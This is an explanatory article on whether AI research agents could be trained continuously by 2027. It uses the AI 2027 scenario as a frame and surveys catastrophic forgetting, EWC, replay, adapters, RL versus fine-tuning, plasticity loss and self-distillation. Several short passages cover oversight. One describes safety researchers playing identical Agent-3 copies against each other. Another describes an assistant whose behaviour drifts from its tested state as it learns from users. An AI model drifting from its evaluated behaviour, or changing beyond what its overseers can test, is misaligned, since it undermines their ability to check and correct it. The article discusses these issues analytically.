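# Could frontier AI research agents be trained continuously while they work by 2027?

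## What would it mean to train a research agent while it works?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more and more of the company's own AI research. Part of the story concerns how those systems learn. AI companies generally train a model, test it and then put it to work, and the working model stays the same until a newer version replaces it. In the chapter for January 2027 OpenBrain abandons that pattern. Its new research agent, Agent-2, is "built to never really finish training". (A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out AI research over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a cluster of computers.)

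The change starts earlier in the story. By late 2025, OpenBrain updates its previous model, Agent-1, so often that AI 2027 calls the phrase "finishes training" "a bit of a misnomer". The company keeps training it on extra data or partly retrains it to patch weaknesses. OpenBrain then trains Agent-2 almost continuously on a growing collection of hard tasks, including video games, coding problems and research problems, and switches every day to a version trained on data from the previous day's version. In March 2027, three huge datacenters full of Agent-2 copies generate training data around the clock, while two more update the model. By June, OpenBrain has a successor, Agent-3, and computing power has become the main limit on the company's progress, so it keeps training its existing model instead of starting giant new training runs.

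As of December 2026 the first of those dates is a month away, but the daily schedule was never a precise prediction. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. In a later note, the team said that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across intellectual work) and that their median estimates were later. They have since moved some dates back. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had to fill in many details it considered individually unlikely. Still, OpenBrain's training method is a much smaller claim than the intelligence explosion around it, and a company could adopt the method without the rest of the story coming true.

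### How companies make a model now

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. *AI 2027* puts the size of an Agent-2 checkpoint at about 3 terabytes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes how developers usually train a model. They first pre-train the network on up to trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and its weights gradually come to capture the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, which needs less computing power. They typically alternate between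 training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

For agents, much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely. If the task is to repair a broken program, the model makes many attempts. The full record of one attempt, including everything the model wrote and every result its tools returned, is called a trajectory. A scoring program checks whether the repaired software passes its tests and gives each trajectory a reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of steps found in successful trajectories more likely and other steps less likely.

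In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day through post-training, since nobody could repeat months of pre-training overnight. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, assumes that pre-training falls from 60% of a leading company's training compute in 2024 to 10% in early 2027, with post-training making up the rest.

After the final tests, the developer releases the model, and its weights stay fixed from then on. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, notes that this is easy to forget because chatbots often seem to remember their users. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. It can recall earlier chats because the software around the model stores facts from them in a separate database and looks them up when they are relevant.

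Those facts reach the model through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or notes the software has put there. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to 25 novels according to Transformer. A model can adapt immediately to information in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. But the adaptation is lost when the text leaves the window, unless a program saved the text and puts it back.

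### One agent's week under three arrangements

Suppose an AI company runs a thousand copies of the same model as research agents. On Monday, one copy is asked to find out why a small experimental model stops improving halfway through training. On Tuesday, after eleven wasted hours, it discovers that the company's data-loading software skips the last file in every folder. How the company trains its agents determines what happens to that discovery.

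Most companies use periodic release, in which the weights stay fixed for weeks or months until a new version replaces them. With this approach, the agent writes the discovery into a notes file. The note stays in its context window for the rest of the week, so the agent works around the fault, but its weights don't change. Another copy that starts a similar job without the note can lose eleven hours to the same fault. The company trains a new version months later, and the training data may or may not include the record of that Tuesday.

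Rolling updates shorten the wait. Every few hours or days, the company switches all its working copies to a newer checkpoint, trained on data pooled from many copies or on separate tasks. For our agent, a new checkpoint is ready each night. On Wednesday morning the agent resumes with new weights and reads its notes to see where it left off. It may well be better at tracking down faults, because the update drew on thousands of scored attempts at similar problems. Its weights probably hold no trace of the skipped file, since its work on Tuesday was at most one record among a great many. The other 999 copies have changed in exactly the same way. By Friday the agent has run on five checkpoints, and its job has had almost no influence on any of them.

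Under individual on-the-job learning, one agent's weights change because of what happened in its own job. The agent is trained on Tuesday's record, so on Wednesday its weights differ from those of every other copy. The company can test whether the training worked by deleting the notes and seeing whether the agent still looks for the last file. But the agent has only one incident to learn from, and the training must leave its other abilities intact. If each of the thousand copies kept a full set of weights of the size *AI 2027* assumes, the company would also have to store 3,000 terabytes of diverging models by the end of the week. Small add-on sets of weights, known as adapters, would cut that figure drastically.

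A company could mix these methods, for example by letting a few agents learn on the job and then training the next shared checkpoint on their records. For the other agents, this would still be a rolling update.

### Which arrangement *AI 2027* describes

OpenBrain uses rolling updates. In the January chapter, it replaces Agent-2's single set of weights every day. The chapter says Agent-2 is effectively "online learning", which might suggest an agent that learns from each thing it does, but it puts the term in quotation marks. A later chapter is more explicit, because in April 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers can play Agent-3 off against itself using "thousands of identical instances", each with a memory that they can erase or detach. If each copy's weights had been trained on its own job, the copies would no longer be identical.

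Agent-3 instead retains things from its work in a long-term memory made of banks of numerical vectors, which replace the written notes that earlier agents used. Some banks are for a single task, and others are shared by all the agents working for one person or company, or on one type of job. So in the scenario, the memory banks can hold knowledge about a particular job while the shared weights hold general skill.

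The *Compute Forecast* supports this reading. For the first quarter of 2027, it gives 30% of the company's computing power to training runs, 27% to generating synthetic data (training data that models produce), 14% to experiments, and 6% to running the agents that do the company's research. The forecast describes these shares as a best guess, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap between 27% and 6% is wide enough that, even with a good deal of error, far more computing power would go into making practice material than into running the agents on real research.

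The same supplement shows why identical copies are convenient. In it, a "copy" is one job running on a model that many other jobs share. In one worked example, 1,000 specialised chips each hold the model once and serve up to 440 jobs at a time, for a total of up to 440,000 copies. Jobs can share a loaded model only while they use the same weights, so giving every copy its own weights would end this sharing.

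It is less clear whether records of real research also enter the training data, though "data generated by the previous version" could include them. AI 2027 is more specific about Agent-4, which appears in September 2027 and trains on long, difficult tasks, mostly in simulations, with some real AI research mixed in. The line between training exercises and real research is blurred in any case. In one of Agent-3's exercises, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. This is close to real research, except that ordinary research jobs often have no score at the end.

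OpenBrain's method is therefore less demanding than the phrase "never really finish training" implies. The company has to produce enough scored tasks, train on them repeatedly without damaging the model, and move thousands of running agents to new weights. It does not need any single agent to learn something lasting from one day's mistakes.

### Where continual learning comes in

Researchers discuss these questions under the heading of continual learning, which means learning new things over time from a stream of experience without losing old abilities. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a definition for agents built on large language models (LLMs). An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, that is, while it is in use. It is an effective continual learner to the extent that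 it:

1. constantly undergoes persistent updates during deployment;
2. learns useful new knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates;
3. does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

Whether an agent undergoes persistent updates is more or less a yes-or-no question, but efficiency and forgetting vary by degree, so the paper places agents on a spectrum.

Under this definition, an update can change the weights, the context window, memory banks, tools or the scaffold, which is the program that calls the model and passes its outputs along. The agent with fixed weights and a notes file is therefore already a weak continual learner, and the authors cite the instruction files that coding agents keep as early examples. They doubt that text will be enough. LLMs seem to them quite bad at handling many interrelated ideas in the context window, so they see a strong case that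 some parts of effective continual learning will require changes to the weights. They also observe that LLM agents together accumulate research experience much faster than any individual person, yet have not become as good at research from start to finish as capable people do after years of practice.

Rolling updates and individual on-the-job learning have trouble with different parts of this definition. A company that replaces a shared model every day can meet the second condition even with inefficient learning, because if a thousand attempts at a task teach the model too little, the company can run a million. The third condition is harder to meet this way, because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, and a small loss each night could add up over hundreds of updates a year. An agent that learns from its own job also risks losing old skills, and it has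 to meet the second condition with only the experience it gets in a few days of work. A developer's success in updating a shared model daily would therefore be weak evidence that one agent can learn its own job. OpenBrain's method could still work even if individual learning remains out of reach through 2027.

The difference also matters for safety, because developers and outside evaluators test models on the assumption that they won't change afterward. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the current order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and imagines a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users instead. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. Training on their satisfaction slowly makes the assistant refuse less, until the original test results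 no longer describe it. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised the same worry at Davos in January 2026. Many of the methods that developers use to make models behave as intended also assume a single static base model, according to the abstract of a conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). Developers could test again at regular intervals, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong series, warns that this would take a lot of resources. With rolling updates, a company can still test each new checkpoint as one fixed set of weights before it switches the copies over, provided that the tests finish before the next checkpoint is due. If each agent learned individually on the job, a company running a thousand agents could have a thousand different models to test every night.

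## Why does new training erase old skills?

Daily updates would be of little use if each one damaged a skill the model already had. Researchers call a sharp loss of old skills during new training "catastrophic forgetting."

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does at a task, in small steps. At each step the training program calculates the gradient, which gives the effect that a slight change in each weight would have on the loss, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers it. Most weights contribute to many skills, but the gradient depends only on the current training examples, so a change that helps with the new task can ruin an old skill without raising the loss.

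A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show this. Suppose task A has the loss (w − 1)² and task B has the loss (w − 3)². Training on A brings w to 1, where A's loss is 0 and B's is 4. The developer then trains on B alone. The gradient of B's loss is 2(w − 3), which is −4 at w = 1, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step moves w to 1.4 and the second to 1.72. By then B's loss has fallen from 4 to about 1.6, while A's has risen from 0 to about 0.5. Training ends at w = 3, with B's loss at 0 and A's at 4.

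Here the two tasks conflict because no value of w suits both. A large network has more weights, so one setting can suit both tasks, but training may still miss it. With two weights, for example, let A's loss be (w₁ − 1)² and B's be (w₁ + w₂ − 3)². After training on A, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is still 0. Raising only w₂, to 2, would solve B without changing A's loss. But B's gradient is the same for both weights, so training on B raises them equally and stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, where B's loss is 0 and A's has risen to 1.

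Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. It largely goes away when a network trains on all its tasks together, because every task then contributes to the gradient. A model that keeps learning after its main training doesn't automatically get that protection.

### Penalties, replay and adapters

One remedy is to hold the important weights in place. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Once the network has learned task A, the training program estimates how much each weight matters to A. While training on B, it then minimises

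L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_B is B's loss, aᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which comes from the Fisher information. Near the bottom of A's loss, Fᵢ equals the second derivative, which is how sharply the loss curves upward as the weight moves away. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

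In the one-weight example, the second derivative of A's loss is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is (w − 1)². Adding it to B's loss puts the minimum at w = 2, where both losses are 1, so A has got worse and B is only partly learned. Raising λ to 3 moves the minimum to w = 1.5, which lowers A's loss to 0.25 but raises B's to 2.25. In the two-weight example, w₂ doesn't affect A's loss, so there is no penalty for changing it, and training ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 with both tasks solved. EWC can prevent avoidable forgetting, but when tasks conflict it can only reduce the loss on one by increasing the loss on the other.

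Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC by training one agent on ten Atari games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the agent's total over the ten games stayed below 1, because it never learned to play more than one. With EWC, it learned several. The method stores two extra numbers per weight, the old value and the importance, so a 3-terabyte checkpoint would need roughly another 6 terabytes, which a large company can afford. Defining "task A" is harder for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of skills and no complete list of them.

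With replay, the developer mixes old examples into the new training data, so the gradient again includes the old task's loss. If half the examples come from A and half from B, the single weight settles at 2, just as it did with the penalty. If only a quarter come from A, it settles at 2.5, with a loss of 2.25 on A and 0.25 on B. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a 25% share of old data on a model with 3 billion weights that learned three tasks in a row. Average forgetting fell from 4.4 percentage points to 2.8, but average final accuracy also fell by 0.6 points.

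Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the amount of data to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Storage matters little to a company that already keeps its training data. Computing power is a bigger concern, especially in reinforcement learning, where old trajectories came from an older version of the model, so faithful replay means attempting the old tasks again. The fictional OpenBrain would get much of replay's protection against forgetting anyway, as long as old tasks stay in rotation as its collection grows.

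Training with a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts only a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the add-on might be two thin blocks, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The program multiplies the thin blocks and adds the result to the original block. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. In the one-weight example, the developer would keep w at 1 and store an add-on of +2 for task B. Both losses would then be 0, provided that something turns the adapter on for task B and off for task A.

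That condition is the main drawback. Lai and colleagues mention systems that route each input to specialised adapters, which makes sense when tasks are easy to tell apart. But a research agent may debug code, read a paper and choose a statistical test within the same hour, and it needs old and new skills together. Keeping the adapter on all the time can disturb old skills much as ordinary training does, and so can merging it into the shared weights. A small adapter also can't represent every change that full training could make.

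### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them word for word. In RL, the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces the good ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight language model. The researchers trained it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and also trained a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can.

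A model that barely learns a new task may forget little for that reason alone, so the researchers compared methods at equal levels of success on the new task. They trained dozens of models with different settings and took the best retention each method achieved at each level. For the language model, they measured retention on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding. With RL, the old scores hardly moved as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the unrelated benchmarks, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop.

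Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict the forgetting. The best one was the KL divergence between the model before and after training, measured on the new task. KL divergence expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The sum is over the possible answers y, and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the model gives answer y before and after training. The paper studies this most closely in a toy problem, where a small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. The network can therefore answer in many different ways and still get a perfect score.

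Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives probability 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.4 to the wrong answer "7". RL rewards both even answers, so it tends to lower the probability of "7" and keep the other two in their old ratio of five to one. The result might be 0.82 for "4", 0.16 for "8" and 0.02 for "7", a KL divergence of about 0.9. If a supervised dataset happened to label every even picture "8", training on it would instead push the probabilities to something like 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. The network would be right just as often, but the KL divergence would be about 2.6, and in the experiments larger shifts were associated with more forgetting.

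KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71% in the language models. Movement in the weights, even when adjusted for importance as in EWC, accounted for only 58% in the toy problem, which is evidence against relying on weight penalties alone. Further experiments support the idea that staying close to the starting model matters more than using RL. When the small network was trained on correct labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL. A variant of RL that learned only from the model's successful answers retained old skills about as well as the full method. RL appears to keep the model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers.

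Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why a larger shift on a new task disturbs old ones, and they say the relationship is unknown at frontier scale. They also did not study RL on data from a slightly older version of the model. OpenBrain's daily schedule trains each version on data from the day before, so their study would only partly cover it.

Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen, which handles both images and text, on a longer sequence of seven question-answering tasks. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best by an average of 10.4 points under supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 under RL. Accuracy on science questions fell from 95.2% to 76.1% under supervised fine-tuning, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% under RL. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test that was not among the seven tasks, the model scored 47.5% before this training, 30.6% after supervised fine-tuning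 and 48.3% after RL.

Some of this gap may come from how the experiments were set up. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher, which moves the weights further at each step. RL also learned some tasks less well, scoring 41.3% on medical images compared with 62.2% for supervised training. But Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for how much each method learned, so the difference between the methods is probably real.

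Lai and colleagues explain it another way. Their RL method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers get the same reward, there is no difference to learn from, so the question changes the weights little. Supervised training still pushes the model toward the given answer. Lai's team also removed the penalty on KL divergence that developers often add to RL, and forgetting on the seven tasks didn't increase. This fits with *RL's Razor*, whose RL runs had no such penalty either. But removing the penalty made training unstable, and Lai's team had to restart several times from earlier checkpoints, which a company that trained every night would want to avoid.

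### Agents that learn one environment after another

A research agent may take hundreds of steps, while answering a question takes one. In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 7 billion weights in simulated environments, first on household chores in ALFWorld, then on online shopping in WebShop, and then on school science experiments in ScienceWorld.

Their method tries to get around a weakness of RL, which learns slowly when the agent almost never succeeds. The agent makes eight attempts at each task. If at least one succeeds, training proceeds by RL alone. If all eight fail, the program adds a supervised step on an expert's demonstration, and the weight of these steps fades to zero as training goes on. The agent thus imitates the expert only where its own attempts give it nothing to learn from. The scores before and after the third environment were:

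| Training on ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.2 | 70.0 | 8.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 65.4 | 25.2 |
| RL | 71.7 | 68.9 | 29.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 68.6 | 65.7 | 31.8 |
| TSRL | 71.5 | 68.3 | 31.9 |

Plain RL retained the most, with TSRL close behind and better at the new task. But RL still lost 2.5 points on the first environment and 1.1 on the second. If every new environment caused losses of that size, training on ten would lower scores on older skills by 11 to 25 points. Losses may not add up so simply, and the test didn't include retraining on the old environments, which a developer could easily do.

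Fu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-weight model to search the web and tested its mathematics before and after. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition, its score fell from 18.4% to 13.3% with RL and to 17.3% with TSRL. On the 2025 edition, both methods raised the score. Each edition has only 30 problems, so these results show little more than that the damage was modest.

Results from other agent experiments are mixed. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion weights using RL across five environments, and report minimal forgetting when they trained on the environments in sequence. Mixing the environments gave a better overall balance. But when they trained the 7-billion-weight model only on BabyAI, a simple grid world, its score on WebShop dropped from 28.6 to 10.3, although its scores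 on the other three environments held steady or improved. RL reduces the risk of forgetting, but training on a narrow set of tasks can still seriously harm a particular skill.

### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also cause the opposite problem, called loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. This could happen even if the network still performs its old tasks as well as before.

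*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn. A network was trained to tell apart two kinds of object in a standard collection of labelled photographs, then another two, and so on for 2,000 pairs. The pairs were equally hard on average, so a network that could still learn normally should have done as well on the last as on the first. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

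The same group, which includes the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, extended the work in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). They used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simulated ant to walk. The ant improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. By 20 million it was failing every time, even though its surroundings hadn't changed. Many units in the failing networks had gone dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to anything, and the weights had grown large.

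Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the least useful units during training. The program keeps a running score for each unit, based on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Every so often, the program picks the lowest-scoring unit that wasn't recently reset, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The reset unit can then start learning, but at first it has no effect on the network's output. In one experiment, the program reset about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. With this change, the image networks kept learning, and so did the ant when the researchers also added a mild penalty on large weights.

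Sutton now goes further and considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In July 2026, he set out to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His new company, Oak Lab, co-founded with his former student Khurram Javed, aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning.

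The published experiments don't establish that resetting little-used units would preserve a large language model's old skills. The largest image network in the *Nature* paper had 18 layers and learned 100 kinds of object, and Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study with large language models was too expensive at the time. More importantly, the experiments tested whether networks could learn new things. The photograph experiment didn't score the network on old pairs, and in the 100-object experiment the researchers kept the old objects in the training data so that forgetting wouldn't confuse the results. Resetting only the least-used units should limit the damage to old skills, but ordinary training steps still overwrite the rest.

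Sutton's wider plan, described in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), may do more. It would give every weight its own learned step size, so the system could learn to change the weights behind old skills more slowly, somewhat as EWC does. A demonstration on a large language model would be much better evidence for the word "totally" than anything so far.

Language models do lose plasticity, at least small ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. At intervals they made a copy, trained it on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. At first the other languages helped. After enough training every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, and larger models held out longer. The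 number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline set in followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. For a billion weights this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion, it gives about 9 trillion tokens. The exponent is below 1, so doubling a model's size less than doubles the training it can take. The smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed together, which means that abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause.

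Extended to a trillion weights, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens. That figure is too uncertain to plan around, because it extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any in the study, and from predicting text to RL. Still, the trend suggests that a very large model could train for longer before this problem appeared. Over a single year of daily updates, forgetting looks like the more immediate danger.

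### A year of daily updates

A year of nightly training means 365 updates. Among these studies, the longest test of what a language model retained used a sequence of seven tasks, and the largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned one new task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues put some models through as many as 384 blocks of training, but those models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers tested new learning rather than retention of old skills.

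Small nightly losses are hard to extrapolate from a week to a year because the total depends on whether the updates move the weights in the same direction. Fu and colleagues use an approximation in which forgetting is proportional to the square of the total distance the weights have moved, with more important weights counting for more. If a year's 365 updates are the same size and point in unrelated directions, total forgetting is about 365 times that of one night. If they all point the same way, it is 365 squared, or about 133,000 times. The approximation only holds near the starting weights and would break down well before forgetting reached that level.

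Small losses are also easy to miss. A model that loses 0.05 points a day on some skill is down 18 points after a year, but the random error on a 1,000-question test is more than a full point. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous day's would therefore reveal almost nothing about slow decline. The company would have to compare it with checkpoints from months earlier, and on skills that the training tasks don't cover.

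A developer that updates one shared model has good ways to limit forgetting. It can train by RL on the model's own attempts, keep old tasks in the mix, and return to an earlier checkpoint when a score drops. Every few months it could also retrain an older checkpoint on all the accumulated tasks together, which would undo some of the forgetting. Each of these methods takes computing power, but none requires a new discovery, so forgetting seems more likely to add to the computing power that rolling updates need than to prevent them.

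Forgetting is harder to prevent in an individual agent learning on its own job. Its experience is narrow, like the grid-world training that hurt the shopping agent, and replaying a broad range of old tasks for each of a thousand agents every night would take a lot of compute. Adapters make it easy to undo a bad update, and newer methods such as on-policy self-distillation and sparse memory updates are designed to make smaller, safer changes. Keeping the weights fixed and relying on notes avoids this kind of forgetting.

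None of these studies trained a frontier-sized model through hundreds of successive RL updates and then tested the skills it was no longer being trained on. Leading developers may have done so privately. A public test would need to run for months, use data from slightly outdated checkpoints as a real rolling system would, and report how much old material the developer had to replay to keep scores steady.

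## Can a model learn from the little data one job provides?

The agent that lost eleven hours to a skipped file has one incident to learn from. A person would probably need only one, but a neural network usually needs more. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. A model is much more sample-efficient when it reads something in its context window than when a developer trains its weights on it.

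*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model learns from training on a short passage. The experiment used passages from a reading-comprehension test and a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. The model could understand the passages when they were in its prompt. Without them, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and only 33.5% after training on the passage.

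### Getting a new fact into the weights

In SEAL, a method developed by Zweiger and colleagues, the model lists things that follow from a passage, and a training program fits a small adapter to the passage and the list. This raised the score to 39.7%. The researchers then used RL to improve the lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five lists, and the program trained a separate copy of the model on each one, tested the copies, and reinforced the list that had worked best. After two rounds the score was 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% that the same model reached when trained on material written by GPT-4.1.

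Two rounds required 500 trial trainings of 30 to 45 seconds each, or about four to six hours if they ran one after another. Every passage also came with questions and answers for testing the copies, but a discovery made at work does not. When the researchers trained one model on a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a model could in principle write any program to update itself, but both studies restricted the model to writing training data and choosing training settings.

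Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, worked on the forgetting. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a short list of trainable numbers. The model looks up only a few slots for each token. Training then changes only the slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. Each slot gets a score:

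score = s × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Here s is the slot's share of all the lookups for the new fact, B is the number of batches of ordinary text in the comparison (1,000), and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. If all 1,000 batches used the slot, it scores 0, however large s is. If only nine batches used it, s is multiplied by 4.6.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. Afterwards, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions had fallen by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained an adapter and 89% when they trained all the weights. Even this method used more than one example per fact, because the researchers reworded each fact many times to fill a batch of 64.

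Developers would prefer to add such a memory to an existing model rather than build a new one. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using a model with half a billion weights. Adding the memory damaged the model at first, so they had to train the new parts on general instructions to repair it. The model then learned new facts with less forgetting than full training caused, although the best rule for choosing slots differed between the two sets of questions they tried.

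"The data-loading software skips the last file" is roughly this kind of fact. Getting faster at finding faults is a skill, and neither the passages nor the trivia tested that.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Developers usually train skills with RL, which relies on repetition. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that this works only if a task can be replayed as well as checked. A developer can put the same broken program into a thousand identical containers and let a thousand agents try to repair it. It is just as easy to check whether an agent bought the right item from an online shop, but a real shop would soon block a thousand bots. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason AI had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, and AI may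 soon build them more cheaply. A court case or an election is much harder to imitate, and it can take months to find out whether a strategy worked.

Patel sees sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected for this reason. The knowledge an agent most needs to learn on the job is often particular to one organisation, such as how its systems fit together and what tends to go wrong. Pooling data from a million other users doesn't supply that knowledge, so the agent has to learn it from a small amount of experience. It can learn in its context window, but the memory this takes grows with every token. Moving the lessons into the weights would solve that problem, but training uses data very inefficiently. Patel roughly estimates that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as people.

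AI research falls between software repair and elections in how easily it can be repeated. An agent can rerun an hour-long experiment from the same saved state hundreds of times, and a developer can build thousands of such exercises. Nobody can do that with a training run that occupies a datacenter for a month, or with a decision about which line of research to pursue next year. Rolling updates can therefore avoid much of Patel's problem by training the model on the parts of research that can be repeated, while an agent that learns from its own job is limited to the experience that job provides.

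### Training a model to work without its notes

Patel suggests that the obstacle may be the loss function, which defines what training tries to achieve. If the company trained the agent on a transcript of its week, the agent would learn to reproduce the transcript, including the eleven wasted hours. On-policy self-distillation has the more useful aim of making the agent act without its notes as it would with them.

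In distillation, a training program adjusts one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. In self-distillation the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher sees the notes. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. For our agent, the procedure would run like this:

1. The student gets a task without the notes, such as finding out why a dataset looks too small, and writes an attempt.
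2. The program runs the teacher over the same attempt with Tuesday's notes in its context window. The teacher writes nothing. At each position, the program records the probabilities the teacher gives to the possible next tokens.
3. The program compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The student writes its next attempt with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

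The loss for one attempt is

L = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v))

where pₜ(v) is the probability that the student gives token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for the same token. This is the KL divergence again, added up over every position. Training minimises its average over the attempts that the student writes.

Suppose the student has written "First I'll check the" and only two words can follow. Without the notes, the student gives a probability of 0.9 to "learning", as in "learning rate", and 0.1 to "last", as in "last file". With the notes, the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. At most other positions the notes barely change the next-word probabilities, so the loss is close to 0 and training changes little there.

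RL would give the whole attempt a single reward, perhaps 0, which wouldn't show which of its 2,000 tokens caused the failure. With only one attempt, GRPO would also have no group average to compare it with. Self-distillation needs no score and produces 2,000 comparisons from the same attempt, which is why researchers call its signal dense. But all 2,000 comparisons depend on the same notes, so if the agent misdiagnosed the fault on Tuesday, training will teach it the wrong diagnosis just as efficiently.

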